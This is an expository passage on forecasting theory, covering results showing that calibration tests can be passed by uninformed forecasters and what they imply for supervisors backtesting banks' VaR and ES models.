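In 1982 Dawid proved that a forecaster who uses the true probabilities will almost certainly be calibrated in this sense in the long run, so a calibration test is fair to experts. Three years later, David Oakes and Dawid showed that no fixed rule for turning past data into forecasts is calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's counterexample, it rains whenever the forecast is below one half and stays dry otherwise. The observed frequency of rain is then 1 in every row of the table with a forecast below one half and 0 in every other row, so every row is wrong by at least 0.5.

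The VaR tracker works on every bounded series despite being a fixed rule, because it controls only the overall exceedance rate. If days are grouped by VaR forecast, an opponent can defeat any fixed rule by setting the loss to its upper limit every day. Losses then exceed every forecast below the limit and none at or above it, so the exceedance rate in each group is either 100% or 0%.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can overcome Dawid's opponent by drawing her forecasts at random. She can then be calibrated on every sequence of wet and dry days, with probability as close to 1 as she likes. The result requires the opponent to choose each day's weather before seeing that day's draw, though the opponent may know her method and all her earlier forecasts. If she tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, the opponent cannot arrange for rain only on the days when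 she says 0.49.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game:

1. Suppose Nature first announces a lottery over all possible weather sequences. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to a value on a fine grid. Her forecasts are nearly correct, so they are nearly calibrated.
2. She therefore has a good reply to every lottery that Nature could announce.
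3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, she must also have a single randomised strategy that does equally well against every sequence, without any announcement.

The proof hardly uses calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used the same idea to prove a much more general result. It applies under these conditions:

- Each period has one of finitely many possible outcomes.
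- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of periods, using only the forecasts issued and the outcomes.
- Whatever process generates the data, someone who forecasts with its true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can then pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

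A one-day test shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster who gives the true probability of rain must have at most a 5% chance of failing. The test then cannot reject a forecast of 50% after either rain or a dry day, because if 50% were the true probability, the forecaster would fail at least half the time. Anyone who forecasts 50% will therefore pass, whatever the true probability is.

Longer tests are harder to pass, but the theorem still holds because a lottery over processes is itself a process, and the third condition requires that someone who knew the lottery would pass. Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret does not help, since a forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known ones. A bank would still need some idea of which tests the supervisor might use, so secrecy may be more useful in practice than in the theorem.

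Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, allow the tester to reject at any time, as in a sequential test. The tester announces the test, then the forecaster draws a complete forecasting rule at random before any data arrive. A test is future-independent if a rejection depends only on the data so far and predictions for periods up to that point. They prove that if such a test rejects the true process with probability at most $\varepsilon$, an uninformed forecaster can pass with probability $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ for any small positive $\delta$, however long the record becomes.

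They also describe a fixed rule for passing the crude check that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 1 if the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, 0 if they add up to more, and 0.5 if the two are equal. The two totals never differ by more than one half.

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) removes the requirement that the test reach its verdict in finite time. Its theorem covers every "Borel" test, which includes practically any test one could write down, but the proof does not construct the strategy. The theorems guarantee that a way of passing exists, but nobody may be able to compute it for a complicated test. A bank needs only the tracker to pass a count of exceedances.

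Foster and Vohra also describe rules that choose which periods to check, such as every period after a wet day. A randomised forecaster can be calibrated on the periods chosen by each rule in any countable list, including the list of all rules a computer could carry out. Adding more test functions to an announced list therefore cannot exclude every uninformed forecaster.

### What carries over to VaR

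Sandroni's theorem concerns probabilities for finitely many outcomes, but it also applies to many VaR tests. If losses have known limits and the bank rounds them to the nearest penny, only finitely many losses are possible. We can treat a test of VaR forecasts as a test of complete predicted distributions that uses only their 95% quantiles. An uninformed forecaster can draw predicted distributions as the theorem prescribes and report the VaR of each. The same argument applies to VaR and ES together.

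The condition that correct forecasts pass under every process is more restrictive here. E-backtesting over a fixed number of days satisfies it, although a bank can pass that test more simply by overstating its risk. A two-sided count of exceedances does not, because correct VaR forecasts can have too few exceedances when losses are rounded and their distribution is therefore discrete. An uninformed bank can still pass the count by using the tracker.

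Calibration within groups of identical VaR forecasts also requires the conditional loss distributions to be smooth enough that a small change in the threshold hardly changes the exceedance probability. With this assumption, Foster and Vohra's argument works again. Without it, choosing at random between two nearby thresholds may not help. For example, if the loss always falls between thresholds of £2.00 million and £2.01 million, it always exceeds the lower one and never exceeds the higher one, so even a forecaster who knew the process could not achieve a 5% exceedance rate at either.

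### Asking for the whole model

These theorems cover tests that use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, as Dawid's weak prequential principle requires. A tester who gives up the principle can do better. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, including what she would forecast after every possible history, even those that do not occur. The test accepts the true process with probability one, but however the forecaster randomizes over theories, there are data sequences on which she is certain to fail.

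For a bank supervisor, this would mean obtaining the model and running it on invented histories. The theorem gives some support to the Basel practice of checking how a model works as well as its track record. But the protection is limited because, as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, an uninformed forecaster can take any finite list of processes and still arrange to pass with high probability if one of them generates the data. There are sequences on which she would fail, but they may be unlikely to occur.

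They also consider what the results mean for forecasters and testers. A forecaster who aims to be calibrated can welcome the results, because they show that she can succeed whatever happens. But a test that anyone can pass is of little use to a tester who wants to know whether the forecaster has any information. Suppose the tester pays £1 million for a forecast and charges a £10 million penalty if the test rejects it, which happens to a true expert 5% of the time. The expert expects to gain £0.5 million, so she accepts. An uninformed forecaster who knows how to pass with the same probability expects the same gain, so the penalty does not deter her.

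### Comparing two forecasters

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that the problem largely disappears if there are two forecasters and one of them knows the true probabilities. Their test compares the probabilities each forecaster assigned to what happened.

Suppose the probability that tomorrow's loss exceeds £5 million is 5% every day. Forecaster A says 5% and forecaster B says 10%. To compare them, a tester multiplies together the probabilities that B gave to each day's outcome and divides by the same product for A. Because A is right, this ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler making fair bets. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever strategy B uses, but A's product reaches 20 times B's after about 180 days on average. B can avoid this only by making forecasts close to A's, in which case it matters little which of them the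 tester believes.

*On comparison of expert* (2017) proves that two natural properties that a comparison should have determine the test almost uniquely. The test is again a function of this likelihood ratio. Comparison succeeds where a single test fails because B has to do as well as someone who knows the process, instead of merely avoiding rejection.

However, the ratio favours one forecaster even when neither knows anything, so beating a rival is evidence of knowledge only if the rival is good. Calculating the ratio also requires probabilities for the outcomes, which VaR figures alone do not provide. Supervisors who have only those figures can compare average pinball scores instead.

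### Restricting the possible processes

Another option is to restrict the class of processes the test must handle. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that uses only forecasts and outcomes. The test accepts correct forecasts whenever the data are exchangeable, and no uninformed forecaster can pass it on every sequence. Exchangeability is far too strong an assumption for market losses.

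Restricting the processes that could have generated the data can also make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni note in their 2008 paper that a tester who knew the data were independent draws from one distribution could work out that distribution from the data alone.

Davis prefers the largest possible class of processes, which leaves a forecaster who fails with no excuse. But a larger class also makes a test easier to pass without knowledge, because the test has to accept the correct forecasts under more processes. A large class therefore strengthens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

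### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, propose judging probability forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For rain forecasts, the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, and the refinement score measures how much the weather varies among those days. An uninformed forecaster can always make the calibration score small, but the refinement score depends on how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

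Suppose dry and wet days alternate. Three forecasters would have these scores:

| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 before dry days, 0.9 before wet days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 before dry days, 0.1 before wet days | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Only the constant forecaster is calibrated, but hers are the only forecasts that carry no information. The last forecaster has the worst Brier score, but anyone who has seen his record can turn his forecasts into perfect ones.

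Each day, a second forecaster hears the original forecast and then reports how often it has rained so far on days with that forecast. If the original forecasts take only a limited number of values, her Brier score in the long run is no higher than the original forecaster's refinement score, whatever the weather. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that she thus beats him by at least his calibration score, which Foster and Hart call "calibeating". With some randomisation, she can also be calibrated herself. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that earlier work had established such guarantees for the Brier and logarithmic scores, and for improving on several forecasters at once.

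A poorly calibrated expert can therefore become calibrated without losing information. But the second forecaster scores at least as well as the expert even though she knows nothing about the weather. When a supervisor compares two banks by their scores, the banks should report at the same time, because otherwise the later one can use the other's knowledge.

A simple version for VaR sorts days by the model's forecast, say into low, medium and high, and runs a separate tracker in each group to correct the model's figure. Each day's group is known before the loss, so the cancellation argument applies within each group. If losses and the model's forecasts are bounded, the exceedance rate tends to 5% in every group that keeps recurring. This removes a constant forecaster's advantage in tests that sort days by the model's forecast, but it does not ensure a low score. That also requires original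 forecasts that distinguish dangerous days from safe ones, and the tracker's steps must be small enough not to obscure that information.
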